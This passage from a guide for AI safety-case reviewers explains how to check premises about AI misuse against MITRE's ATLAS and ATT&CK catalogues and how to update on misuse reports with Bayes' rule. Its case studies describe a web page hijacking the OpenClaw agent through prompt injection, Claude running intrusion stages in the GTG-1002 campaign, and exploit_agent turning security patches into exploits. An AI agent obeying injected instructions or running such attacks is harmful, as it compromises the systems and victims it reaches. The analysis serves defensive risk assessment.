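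Neither catalogue covers biological research, so they can't help with premise C, which is about weapons biologists who covertly use frontier models. Premises about scams may fit better with MITRE's Fight Fraud Framework, which describes fraudsters' tactics and techniques.

### How an entry gets into ATLAS

Anyone can propose a technique, mitigation or case study through the ATLAS website. MITRE's staff also write entries, often with companies that work with its Center for Threat-Informed Defense. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes new submission tools and a move to monthly releases.

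ATLAS can include techniques that have never been used against a real victim. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations", whereas ATLAS also includes realistic demonstrations by security researchers and AI red teams, who attack systems to test them. Since September 2025, MITRE has given ATLAS techniques one of three maturity labels to show how strong the evidence is (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025).

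| Label | Evidence required | Effect on a premise that no attacker has used the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | It worked in a research or academic setting. | None |
| Demonstrated | It worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. | None, though the premise can no longer rest on the technique being impractical |
| Realised | A threat actor used it in a real incident that targeted an AI-enabled system. | Refutes it, if the evidence for the incident is sound |

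One incident is enough for a technique to get the highest label, and further incidents would not change it. The label should also stay the same if attackers stop using the technique, because they will still have used it once. A premise that attackers no longer use a technique therefore needs other evidence.

MITRE's data file labels each case study as an incident or an exercise, so a reviewer can count the labels to find the share of real attacks. The headline totals combine the two, and other people's summaries often omit the distinction. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), for instance, gives the August total as 57 case studies and calls them all "real-world", although at least one was a researchers' demonstration.

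### The incident-sharing scheme

MITRE's scheme for sharing anonymised incidents is separate from its public case studies. When someone submits an incident, MITRE considers their organisation for membership of the group that receives the data. A company outside the Frontier Model Forum, or an organisation that reviews safety cases, could therefore gain access to private evidence by submitting an incident.

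That evidence would be hard to count. The scheme covers accidents as well as attacks, so the number of incidents is not the number of attacks. Anonymising an incident protects the victim but makes it harder to tell whether a newspaper or a developer has already described the same case.

### The OpenClaw report

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can make decisions and carry out tasks without continuous human oversight. On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of it with four case studies and seven new techniques. This was the first ATLAS rapid response report, a format for analysing new AI security problems without waiting for a regular release. The investigators also looked for chokepoints, which are techniques that would be useful to block because attackers depend on them.

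Sundar (2026) announced the report in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, writing that MITRE had analysed "OpenClaw incidents". But at least one of the four case studies was an exercise rather than an attack, and is labelled as such in PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*, a copy of the ATLAS record. In the exercise, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could make OpenClaw run a malicious script, which then planted lasting instructions so that an attacker could keep sending the agent commands.

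The demonstration is good evidence that someone could take over an agent through a web page, but it does not refute the premise that no threat actor has done so. A reviewer who took "incidents" literally would have removed that premise from the register because of a laboratory test.

In a passage that Adversa AI quotes, MITRE also described the seven techniques as fairly mature because each had been "either demonstrated or realized elsewhere in the wild". Because of the "or", this would be true whether attackers had used six of the techniques or only one, so the labels on the individual techniques are more informative.

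A developer that read the report could have tested its own agent against these techniques the same week, whereas one that waited for its annual safety case review might not have considered them until 2027. Newly reported techniques are a reason to test the agent again, whether or not anyone has been attacked with them.

### Why the catalogue grows

ATLAS has more than tripled in size since 2021. In the table, the totals combine techniques and sub-techniques.

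| Release | Techniques and sub-techniques | Case studies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 47 | 13 | MITRE |
| September 2025 | 112 | 33 | MITRE |
| November 2025 | 140 | 42 | Vectra AI |
| August 2026 | 170 | 57 | EC-Council |

The November figures come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. EC-Council's figure of "170 techniques" probably includes sub-techniques, since techniques and sub-techniques together already came to 140 nine months earlier.

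ATLAS gained 28 techniques and sub-techniques between September and November 2025. Attackers may have invented some of them that autumn, but much of the growth in ATLAS comes from people recording methods that already existed or that researchers had devised. For example, MITRE worked with Zenity, an AI agent security company, to adapt part of Zenity's list of ways to attack agents, which added 14 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS in one update.

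MITRE's Secure AI project had a larger effect. Cunningham and Dotter report that the phase that ended in April 2026 helped develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 20 case studies and 10 mitigations. Sixteen companies contributed, including five banks, several security firms and Microsoft. Their staff presumably knew most about threats to systems like their own. If the companies had contributed half as much time, ATLAS would probably have grown more slowly, regardless of what attackers were doing.

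The number of techniques in ATLAS doesn't measure how often attackers use them. If attackers used indirect prompt injection ten times last year and ten thousand times this year, ATLAS would list the same technique in both years, perhaps with a few more case studies this year. The catalogue would grow by four entries if MITRE split that technique into five more specific ones, even if attacks had stopped.

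ATT&CK's campaigns are not a count of attacks either. ATT&CK had 55 campaigns in October 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and only six more a year later. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online ledger, lists 177 reported attacks from 1 January to 17 November 2026 in which attackers used or may have used AI. ATT&CK covers cyberattacks of every kind, so a reader who treated its campaigns as a count would wrongly conclude that cyberattacks overall were far rarer than AI-assisted ones.

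A ledger that gives each operation one entry is better for checking a premise about frequency. *AI Hacking Incidents* grades 146 of its 289 entries since 2023 as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. If the confirmed entries are separate operations, they refute a premise that there have been fewer than 100 AI-assisted attacks since 2023. However, *AI Hacking Incidents* cautions that it counts published reports, and only 57 of its entries have two or more independent publishers. Its yearly total rose from 80 in 2025 to 177 in less than eleven months of 2026, but journalists and security firms were probably also paying more attention to AI.

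### What ATT&CK has no code for

Guru and colleagues mapped a year of banned accounts to ATT&CK, and every observation fitted an existing category. This does not support premise A, that attackers use AI to speed up known methods and gain no new offensive capability, because the categories are too broad to test it. Breaking into a website through a flaw that a model has just discovered falls into the same category, "Exploit Public-Facing Application", as using a flaw that has been public for years.

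The individual actions fitted existing codes, but Guru and colleagues found no code for a model that runs the stages of an attack by itself, changes course based on what it finds, or acts without human intervention. They consider these behaviours the best way to recognise the most dangerous actors. The missing codes help explain why GTG-1002 had the maximum risk score but did not stand out by its number of techniques. Across all the accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27.

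MITRE's own entry for the GTG-1002 campaign has the same gap. MITRE coded Claude's search of database tables for privileged users as "Account Discovery" and the group's logins with stolen passwords as "Valid Accounts". A team of people typing every command would have received the same codes. The code closest to autonomy is "Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence", which records that the group had access to Claude Code, but someone who used a chatbot to write one phishing email could get it too. MITRE notes only in the written descriptions that the agents worked "with minimal human involvement".

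The entry also shows how much the number of techniques depends on who does the coding. MITRE lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques for the campaign, compared with Anthropic's 30. Anthropic names three that MITRE does not list. Two of these, logging in to other machines remotely and exploiting services on them, are forms of lateral movement, which MITRE mentions in its summary. Part of the difference comes from the versions of ATT&CK. Anthropic used version 18, while MITRE's list includes "Generate Content", which the security company SCYTHE identifies as new in version 19.

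MITRE cites Anthropic's November 2025 report as its source, so its entry is not a second confirmation that the campaign took place.

A reasonable explanation for the gap is that MITRE records attackers' behaviour rather than their tools, as Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) notes. A defender who finds a stolen password in use has much the same work to do whether a person or a model typed it. But a reviewer checking premise B needs to know how many people the attack required, and that depends on how much the model did alone. Deciding what to attack next is also arguably a behaviour, even if a model decides.

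Guru and colleagues want ATT&CK to add categories for autonomous behaviour that apply across techniques, and wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic was discussing this with MITRE. MITRE had already made some changes in version 19, released on 28 April, which included the GTG-1002 campaign and a technique called "Query Public AI Services".

Version 20 of ATT&CK followed on 13 October with what MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques. Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, counts nine additions in all, including direct and indirect prompt injection. These two describe how an attacker gets instructions into a model, not how a model runs an attack. Because ATT&CK now includes them, ATLAS is no longer the only catalogue to check for a premise about prompt injection.

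MITRE mentions no category for autonomous orchestration in its summary of version 20. But Guru and colleagues' finding strictly applies to version 18, so a register should give that version number, and a reviewer should search the current change log before repeating the finding.

### Checking a premise against the catalogues

The following procedure uses the catalogues to find cases and avoids treating their size as evidence:

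1. Identify the method in the premise and look up the matching techniques. Start with ATLAS if the AI system is the target and with ATT&CK if it is the attacker's tool.
2. Record the catalogue's version, the techniques, any ATLAS maturity labels, and the campaigns or case studies already listed.
3. Compare this record with each new release. ATLAS now has monthly releases, and the last three major versions of ATT&CK came out about six months apart.
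4. If a label changes to realised or a relevant case appears, read the original report. Check that it describes a real attack, when the attack happened, and whether the register already contains it.
5. Write down any part of the premise that the techniques cannot express, and name another source that could test it.

The date in step 4 is easy to get wrong. If MITRE learns in December about an attack from March, it may change the label in December. But the premise was already false in March, and any decision that relied on it between those dates may need review.

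| Premise | What to watch | What the catalogues cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| A: Attackers gain no new offensive capability from frontier models. | "Develop Capabilities: Exploits" and "Exploit Public-Facing Application" in ATT&CK, and new campaigns that used AI | Whether a flaw was already public, and whether a person or a model found it |
| B: Breaking into ten or more organisations takes at least two professional hackers. | New ATT&CK campaigns that used AI | How many people took part, their skill, and how much the model did alone |
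| C: No weapons biologist is covertly using a frontier model for a programme's work. | Nothing | The whole premise |
| No threat actor has taken over someone else's AI agent through a web page. | Indirect prompt injection in both catalogues, and the maturity label in ATLAS | How often it happens |

A new technique code would rarely be enough to confirm or refute premises A and B. The campaign entry is more useful because it leads to a report that may describe the flaw or the people involved. A maturity label could almost directly refute only one of the four premises, the one about web pages, though a reviewer would still have to confirm that the incident involved a web page and not, for example, a malicious email.

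MITRE also renames and reorganises entries. In September 2025 it renamed the ATLAS technique "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation", so a reviewer who searched for the old name might conclude that MITRE had dropped the technique.

ATT&CK had a bigger change in version 19. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describe how it split the "Defense Evasion" tactic into "Stealth", for hiding from security tools, and "Defense Impairment", for disabling them. Under version 18, Guru and colleagues found that 84.4% of the accounts used Claude for defence evasion. If a later study reported, hypothetically, 60% for stealth and 50% for defence impairment, neither figure would show that defence evasion had fallen. Adding them would double-count accounts that did both, so a comparison with 84.4% would require counting the accounts that did at least one of the two.

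## Deciding how far a report, or silence, should move a premise

After dating and grading a report, a reviewer has to decide how much it changes the probability that a premise is true. Bayes' theorem gives a rule for this. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the premise were true with how likely it would be if the premise were false:

new probability = (T × p) / (T × p + F × (1 − p))

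Here *p* is the probability of the premise before the evidence is considered, *T* is the chance of seeing the evidence if the premise is true, and *F* is the chance of seeing it if the premise is false. If *T* and *F* are equal, the probability stays at *p*, however striking the evidence looks.

Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident that no attacker has used a model to find an unpublished software flaw. If an attacker has done this, there is a 15% chance that a developer will catch and publish the case within a year. If no attacker has, a report could still appear by mistake. For a report with malware samples and separate confirmation, the reviewer might put the chance of a mistake at 0.1%:

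(0.001 × 0.8) / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2) = 0.026

The reviewer's confidence falls from 80% to about 3%. If the report contained only a developer's summary, the reviewer might put the chance of a mistake at 5%, and confidence would fall only to 57%. Grading a report in effect estimates the chance of a mistake.

A strong report still greatly lowers a reviewer's confidence in a premise when most cases go unpublished. If developers published only 3% of such cases instead of 15%, the reviewer's confidence would still fall to 12%.

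### What the rule does to each type of premise

The probabilities in this table are invented, but the differences between the rows would survive most reasonable changes to them.

| Type of premise | Example | New evidence | Chance of evidence if true | Chance if false | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something exists | Someone sells covert access to frontier models. | One strong report | 15% | 0.1% | 50% | 99% |
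| Something does not happen | No attacker has used a model to find an unpublished flaw. | One strong report | 0.1% | 15% | 80% | 3% |
| How often it happens | It happens 1,000 times a year (the alternative is ten). | At least one report | 100% | 80% | 50% | 56% |
| Which way it is moving | Misuse is rising. | The number of published cases doubles | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| An upper limit on what actors can do | A non-expert with AI cannot match a cybersecurity apprentice. | A report of a novice who failed | 30% | 25% | 80% | 83% |

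One good case nearly settles whether a kind of misuse happens, but it is weak evidence of how often. If developers publish 15% of cases, ten cases a year would produce at least one report in about 80% of years, and a thousand would do so almost every year. A reviewer would therefore probably see at least one report at either rate.

The doubled count moves the fourth premise only slightly because better detection could also have produced it. Better detection could likewise explain the rise in higher-risk accounts that Anthropic banned. The novice's failure barely moves the fifth premise, but a documented success by a novice would move it about as far as the strong report moved the second premise.

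Nobody knows these chances exactly, so it helps to repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible values. If the premise would need rewording in both cases, the reviewer doesn't need a better estimate. The reviewer should also avoid starting from 0% or 100%, because the formula then gives the same answer whatever the evidence.

### A year without a report

Silence is evidence too, and its strength depends on the inclusion probability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a particular group is misusing a developer's models, and a 15% chance that the developer would detect, investigate and publish the case within a year. If the group is misusing the models, a year of silence has a probability of 85%. If it is not, silence is certain, ignoring mistaken reports:

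(0.85 × 0.2) / (0.85 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) = 0.175

The silent year lowers the figure only from 20% to about 17.5%. With an inclusion probability of 90%, it would fall to about 2.4%:

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) = 0.024

The calculation can be repeated for each silent year only if the group has a fresh 15% chance of exposure every year. Five silent years would then bring the figure down to about 10%. But perhaps 15% of such groups are careless and get caught in the first year, while the rest hide well enough never to be caught. In that case, the figure would stay at 17.5% after the first year, however long the silence lasted.

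Silence is stronger evidence against widespread misuse. If the 20% were the probability that ten separate groups were all misusing the models, the chance of no report about any of them would be 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, and silence would lower the probability of such misuse from 20% to 4.7%. A reviewer can therefore be fairly doubtful that a kind of misuse is common while remaining unsure whether it happens at all.

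The inclusion probability also varies within a single statement. In February, Google (2026) wrote that it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for skilled and usually state-backed groups. This is some evidence that no such attacks on Gemini occurred, because Google is well placed to notice them. It is weaker evidence about Claude or ChatGPT, because Google would see far less of an attack on those.

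### The missing Fable and Mythos cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report contains two easily confused statements about its Fable and Mythos models. In the chapter on hacking, Anthropic writes that it found no malicious activity on them. For the report as a whole, it says that only one of the published misuse cases, a case of illicit distillation, involved these models. The second statement is weaker because Anthropic published only notable cases. It could be true even if someone had used Fable to commit an ordinary fraud.

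Anthropic credits its safeguards, and some evidence supports this. Zhipu switched to older models after Fable's safeguards degraded its results, and the bird flu researcher could use only Anthropic's weakest class of models. But if attackers were trying Fable and failing, Anthropic should have seen the attempts. Either it doesn't count failed attempts as malicious activity, or few attackers tried. The number of suspected attackers whose requests the safeguards blocked would help show which explanation is right.

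Limited access could also explain the absence. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) dates the release of Mythos to April, so attackers had at most five of the nine months covered by Anthropic's report to misuse it. If Fable came out on 1 July, as a Moonshot employee said, they had two months to misuse that model.

The number of customers also matters. Suppose Anthropic found 30 hacking operations on its older models, and Fable and Mythos had two customers for every hundred on the older ones. At the same rate of misuse, Anthropic would expect to find 0.6 operations on the newer models, so it would have a 55% chance (e^−0.6) of finding none even if the safeguards made no difference. With twenty customers for every hundred, it would expect six, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.25%. Anthropic could resolve much of this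 uncertainty by publishing the number of customers for each model and the dates they had access.

The third possibility is that Anthropic missed cases. Stolen keys, relays and zero data retention hide users of strong and weak models equally well. US agencies also listed Fable 5 among the models that Moonshot distilled. If they are right, Anthropic either missed or left out a second distillation case involving Fable.

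A starting figure of 20% also seems low here, because attackers have reason to want the strongest model. A reviewer who began with an 80% chance that at least one group had used Fable or Mythos for hacking would lower it to 77% if the inclusion probability were 15%, and to 29% if it were 90%. Anthropic probably watches these models more closely than its older ones, which supports the higher inclusion probability, but the short period and the delay before publication support the lower one.

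Safeguards and short exposure together are probably the main explanation, though the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. The register can list Anthropic's finding, with an end date of August 2026, as modest support for a premise that Fable and Mythos are rarely used for hacking. The finding can't support a premise that nobody has used them for hacking.

### Google's November 2026 report

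On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published an issue of its tracker titled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". In the September issue, it had reported no fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google had since found an exposed server running exploit_agent, a system that combined several AI agents and used both frontier models and locally hosted ones.

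Exploit_agent compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security patch. The difference can reveal the flaw that the patch repairs. The system then writes an exploit and runs it, presumably against websites that have not yet installed the patch. Google thinks attackers may find this more efficient than searching for zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) because a patch gives the model a limited amount of code to examine.

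The server also held data stolen from victims, scripts for guessing passwords, and scripts for installing webshells, which let an intruder control a web server remotely. One script removed other attackers' webshells. The victims' data suggested that the hackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Otto reports that Google named no group or state and based its description of the hackers on Russian comments in the code.

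One of those comments is an instruction for the user to enter the keys for the AI models "right here, not in the chat". It is poor evidence of how many people were involved, because one member of a team could have written it for another, or a coding assistant could have written it for a single user.

Google wrote that threat actors had, for the first time, automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" with no human in the loop. Otto's article describes the first cyberattack run by AI with no human at any stage. Google's quoted claim covers only the steps from examining a patch to running the exploit. People still had to build or install the system and supply the keys, and they may have handled what came after the break-in.

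The stolen data also doesn't prove that exploit_agent worked well, since the operator could have obtained some of it by guessing passwords. Another comment, quoted in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), calls the system a "pilot". *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into.

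Other attackers used frameworks that anyone can download, most of them built for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. One used Cairn in an intrusion against the US aerospace sector. Another scanned organisations across Asia with a modified version of PentAGI between late August and early October. A group linked to China was building its own framework, probably for espionage. Markovic also describes an alert of 13 November in which the FBI warned that attackers had been using the framework ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. Google Threat Intelligence Group had issued advice on such intrusions two weeks earlier in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026).

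The report also contains evidence about speed. In late August, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut's print management software before a patch existed. Researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. A campaign that probably also relied on language models began three days later and hit hundreds of organisations. A safety case premise that defenders have weeks to install a patch would need to change.

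Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. These figures don't show whether AI found the flaws. The 22 probably include the two PaperCut flaws.

AI also produced many exploits that don't work. After the makers of PHP, a language used to build websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most failed. The attack frameworks leave obvious traces, and Google describes this as trading "stealth for velocity".

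Some findings concern other premises. Criminals ran AI models on companies' stolen cloud accounts, which cost some victims more than $100,000 in a day, a hundred times the whole budget of the non-expert in the cyber inability template. A commercial contractor was using Gemini to build a platform meant to run more than 100,000 social media accounts. The platform was still under construction, so the case is evidence that the contractor wanted to operate at that scale, but not that it did.

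The report supports some claims better than others. It is strong evidence that someone built exploit_agent and connected it to capable models, because Google examined the server. It is moderate evidence that the system broke into websites without help, and no evidence of how common such attacks are. Google also has a commercial interest in the subject. It announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" in a statement accompanying the report, and a companion post, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), promotes its AI Threat Defense product.

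### Premise A, on new capabilities

Five later reports bear on premise A, which dates from October 2025.

| Report | Old wording | Evidence | Grade | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | None | No novel capability in three cyber cases | Moderate for OpenAI's models, weak for others | Attackers speed up known methods and gain no capability that public sources lack. |
| Google, November 2025 | As above | Malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while running | Moderate | Unchanged |
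| Google, May 2026 | As above | An exploit for an unpublished flaw, probably written by a model | Strong that a model wrote it, weak that a model found the flaw | Unchanged, but marked as doubtful |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | As above | The group in Hunan found unpublished flaws with Claude. | Fairly strong | Attackers mostly speed up known methods, but some have used frontier models to find unpublished flaws. |
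| Google, November 2026 | As in September | Exploit_agent works from published patches. | Strong on how it works | Unchanged |
| Help Net Security, November 2026 | As in September | AI agents exploited a zero-day in a real attack. | Moderate | Unchanged, with a note that attackers may also have used such a flaw |

In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group called the new malware the start of "a new operational phase of AI abuse". A new kind of tool refutes premise A only if it gives attackers a method or flaw they could not have found in public sources, and malware that changes itself to avoid detection is much older than language models.

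Google's May finding came closer. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the company said it believed the exploit "was developed with AI", which does not establish who found the flaw.

The Hunan case showed that the premise was false because Claude itself searched for the flaws. According to the premise, people preparing or carrying out attacks do not gain such a capability at all, and this group had gained one. The observation listed in the register, a documented attack, had not occurred, as Anthropic reports only that the group confirmed the flaws in its lab. The register should also have listed flaws found during preparation.

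An actual attack may have followed. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that agents directed by Cairn exploited a zero-day in a medical imaging application after failing to break in for a day. That sequence suggests the agents found the flaw themselves. A reviewer would still need to confirm this and, because premise A covers only frontier models, find out which model the agents used.

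Premise A should be narrowed rather than dropped. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told Newsweek that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but faster and on a larger scale. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), from Palo Alto Networks, also describes autonomous agents that relied on standard tools. But "mostly" is based on cases that investigators happened to see, so a safety case should not depend heavily on it.

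### Premise B, on the size of the team

Premise B began as the claim that breaking into ten or more organisations in one campaign takes at least two people with professional hacking experience.

| Report | Old wording | Evidence | Grade | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | At least two professionals | GTG-1002 broke into a handful of organisations. | Moderate | Unchanged, because the campaign was too small |
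| Anthropic, September 2026 | At least two professionals | A single activist broke into at least 14 organisations. | Strong on the victims, moderate on the number of people | At least one person with professional hacking experience |
| NorForge and SecurityWeek, October 2026 | At least one professional | Several actors used Cairn against more than 100 organisations. | Moderate on scale, nothing on skill | Unchanged |
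| Google, November 2026 | At least one professional | Exploit_agent | Nothing on the number of victims or operators | Unchanged |

The activist's case makes the original wording of premise B less likely to be true but doesn't rule it out, because Anthropic could have mistaken a team for one person. Suppose a reviewer was 70% confident in the premise, and estimated a 2% chance of such a mistaken report if the premise was true and a 15% chance of a report if it was false. The reviewer's confidence would fall to about 24%, which is low enough to change the wording. It would fall further if Anthropic explained how it knew that only one person was involved.

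The October evidence matters partly because it came from a security company, NorForge, rather than a model developer. NorForge's *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) reports more than 20 exposed control panels that were probably tied to malicious activity and shows how operators chose targets and directed agents. NorForge also found panels that seemed to belong to legitimate security tests, so someone had to judge which were criminal.

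A day later, *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reported that at least three threat actors had abused Cairn. If eleven or fewer actors broke into more than 100 organisations between them, at least one must have broken into ten or more. The campaign size in premise B is therefore no longer unusual. The operators' skill is still unknown, and the two publications may describe some of the same attacks, so a reviewer should check for overlap before counting them separately.

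The narrower wording still stands mainly because nobody has documented a campaign of that size by people known to lack experience. Investigators rarely learn an attacker's history, so such a case has a low inclusion probability, and its absence from reports is weak support for the premise. The activist may also have lacked professional experience. A developer should keep the narrower premise under review and check whether its safety case would still hold if one novice could run such a campaign.

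### Premise C, on weapons biologists

One later report bears on premise C, which dates from February 2026.

| Report | Old wording | Evidence | Grade | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None | No reported user of this kind | Weak | No weapons biologist is covertly using a frontier model for a programme's work. |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | As above | Scientists, some with military links, used Claude covertly for dual-use research. | Fairly strong on covert use, nothing on weapons work | State-linked scientists covertly use frontier models for dual-use research, and the safety case assumes that some work for weapons programmes. |

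No report has refuted premise C, since Anthropic did not link any of the scientists to a weapons programme. If a reviewer was 80% confident in premise C and thought the September cases were twice as likely if it was false as if it was true, their confidence would fall to 67%.

The larger change is that the silence on which the premise rested is now even weaker evidence than it was at the start, because the hidden platform in the first of the September cases showed that dozens of scientists could use frontier models covertly.

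Premise C should be withdrawn, although nobody has shown it to be false. Narrowing it to "no developer has reported such a user" would make it accurate but useless, because a developer needs to know what its safeguards must withstand. It is safer to assume that such users exist. Google's November report doesn't affect this decision because it concerns other kinds of misuse, and would be equally likely not to mention weapons biologists whether or not they existed.

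As of December 2026, the latest evidence in the three entries dates from 23 and 24 November. Each entry should record the date of its latest evidence and the date of the check.

### Mistakes in updating

Headlines can lead readers to move a premise further than the evidence allows. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* takes its title from a remark by Hultquist in September. He was describing a working assumption for defenders, and a register that cited it as a finding would treat that assumption as evidence that all threat actors use AI. Figures can also differ within one article. Arghire's headline says Cairn's users hacked "over 100" organisations, while the summary says their operations hit "hundreds".

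A change in how a developer publishes its reports can be mistaken for a change in misuse. After OpenAI switched from compiled reports to separate posts, its publications rose from one in February 2026 to three from July to October, while the operations they covered fell from seven to four. We can't tell from either count whether misuse changed.

Dramatic language has a similar effect. Google announced a new phase in November 2025, described a shift to "industrial-scale application" in May 2026, and reported a significant threshold that November. If most issues of a series announce a turning point, the announcement is almost as likely in a quiet quarter as in a busy one, so the reviewer should update on the cases reported rather than on the announcement.

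Findings, including reassuring ones about safeguards, also go out of date when developers release new models. Anthropic's statement on Fable and Mythos covers activity up to August 2026, so a version released in the autumn needs its own evidence.

A report can come out months after the event it describes. In September, Google described attackers who used AI agents to steal large numbers of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026) places the observation in the second quarter, so it was at least ten weeks old when Google described it. A reviewer who dated it to September would think a premise about attack speed had held all summer. Exploit_agent raises the same problem, because the system Google found in the autumn may already have been running when Google reported seeing none.

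A ban also doesn't show that a group has stopped operating. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that "Stop News", a probably Russian influence operation it had disrupted before, had returned and was using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI also linked "A2Z", an actor it had disrupted in 2024, to an operation that Anthropic had exposed. If a premise depends on how many groups are active, the register should list a banned group as "banned on this date, later activity unknown" until someone has evidence that it stopped.
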